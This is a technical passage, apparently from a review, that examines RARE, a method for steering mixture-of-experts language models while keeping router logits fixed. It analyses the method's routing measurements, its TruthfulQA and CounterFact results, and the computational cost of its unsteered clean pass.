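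At low strengths, the first-layer curve should be close to a straight line whose slope can be predicted from the density of small boundary gaps. A later layer's curve may depart from a straight line even at low strengths if one flip in an earlier layer triggers several more.

### Steering with the router logits held fixed

*RARE* is the most direct attempt so far to steer MoE models without changing their routing. It covers six models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Phi-mini-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. In each model, it steers more than half of the layers, choosing those where the average states of two contrasting sets of examples differ most in direction. At every steered layer, it projects out the router-visible part of the steering vector. At the layers where the router logits differ most, it also resets the router-visible part of the state to its value in a stored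 unsteered run, called the clean pass.

The case for preserving the routing rests partly on a comparison of prompts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Adding a prefix that makes the model decline a request changed the routing by a divergence of 0.010 for coding requests and 0.035 for translation requests. The divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.415. *RARE* infers that routing depends mainly on what a request is about, and that a model can change its behaviour while following much the same path of experts. However, the first two figures come from comparing the same words with and without a prefix, while the third comes from comparing different words. Some of the difference between these figures would therefore appear even if routing did not depend on the subject.

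To check its method, *RARE* measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the router logits of steered and unsteered runs on Mixtral. Without projection, the average distance was 0.038 at layer 17 and reached 0.119 at layer 27. With both projection and correction, it was below 10⁻⁵ at 12 of the 16 layers reported and was largest at layer 25, at 0.004.

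The increase between layers 17 and 27 reflects more than propagation, because the method adds vectors at many layers and the later ones cause new shifts. The corrected figures are also oddly regular. From layer 17 to layer 32, their leading digits rise from 2.7 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1 or 0.2, while their powers of ten vary irregularly between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³. Measurements are unlikely to follow such a sequence by chance, so the exact values need replication before anyone relies on them.

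Even an accurate cosine distance between router logits doesn't measure how often steering changes the selected experts. In the running example, the logits are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3. Adding 1 to each gives a cosine distance of 0.016 but leaves the selection unchanged. Lowering B to 1.44 and raising C to 1.46 gives a distance of only 0.0004, but C replaces B in the selection.

Small cosine distances also understate the change, because the distance grows with the square of the change. The null model of independent normal logits roughly estimates how many flips might accompany these distances. The third column of the table counts only swaps between the second- and third-ranked of eight experts, so the total would be higher.

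| Cosine distance | Change in the logits, as a share of their length | Boundary pairs swapped under the null model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | at least 47% | 33% |
| 0.038 | at least 27% | 25% |
| 0.004 | at least 9% | 11% |
| 0.00001 | at least 0.4% | 0.7% |

These percentages suggest that unprojected steering probably changed many selections, and that the correction removed most but perhaps not all of those changes at the worst layer. They do not describe Mixtral itself, whose real boundary gaps could be wider or narrower. Counting the changed sets would show how many selections actually changed, and the same two runs already contain the data.

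### Whether preserved routing explains the better results

*RARE* reports large gains on two ordinary steering tasks. The first uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model assigns the truthful answer the highest probability among the choices. The vectors came from 200 questions and the test used 200 others. Average accuracy over the six models rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, with gains of 12.5 to 23.5 points in individual models. The standard error for one model is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

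The second task uses CounterFact, a collection of altered facts. An edit succeeds if the model gives the false replacement a higher probability than the true answer. Steering raised the success rate over 200 facts from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

The study tested five ways of building the vector, all with the routing safeguards. It also tested RepE, an existing method that uses the main direction of variation between contrasting examples and has no routing safeguards. The table gives averages over the six models.

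| Method | Routing safeguards | Truthful answers | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | no | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Principal subspace | yes | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| Difference of means | yes | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Linear probe | yes | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
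| Covariance matching | yes | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The main results come from covariance matching, called AffineGaussian in the paper, which adjusts the difference of means to account for the different spreads of the two sets.

The lead over RepE could come from the preserved routing or from how the vector is built, since the methods differ in both. How the vector is built has a large effect on TruthfulQA, where covariance matching beats the plain difference of means by 12.1 points even though both have the safeguards. The difference of means beats RepE by only 4.3 points. Neither task includes a comparison of the same vector at the same strength with and without the safeguards, which would isolate the effect of routing.

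The only comparisons of steering with and without preserved routing concern safety-related behaviour, where preserving the routing made steering more effective. That result makes a benefit on the other tasks plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. *RARE* also gives no results for the projection alone or the correction alone, so it is unclear whether the second step, which takes more computation, is necessary.

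The approach is limited because preserving the router logits protects only the choice of experts. Those experts still receive a changed input and can produce a different answer. In this experiment, the edits also changed the model's answers for most of the neighbouring facts tested. Linear discriminant analysis had more successful edits than the difference of means and preserved nearly three times as many neighbouring facts, so more effective editing didn't always do more damage.

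### The cost of the clean pass

The correction needs the unsteered router input for every token. For a fixed text, one can compute it beforehand. During generation, the next token isn't known until the steered model produces it, so the unsteered model must also process each new token as it appears, with its own attention cache. This roughly doubles the computation and the cache memory, although the two runs can share one copy of the weights.

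Storing the full router inputs for all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 197 kilobytes per token in a 16-bit format. Most of that is unnecessary. With x⁰ for the unsteered router input and x′ for the steered one, the corrected input is equal to

x′ + Q(Qᵀx⁰ − Qᵀx′)

which uses only the router-visible coordinates of x⁰. There are at most 128 of these per layer, so 12 kilobytes per token are enough.

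A single projection at the steered layer takes very little compute, because one can project the vector once and reuse it for every token. Whether the clean pass is worth the extra compute depends on how many selections still change in later layers after that projection, which the protocol above measures.
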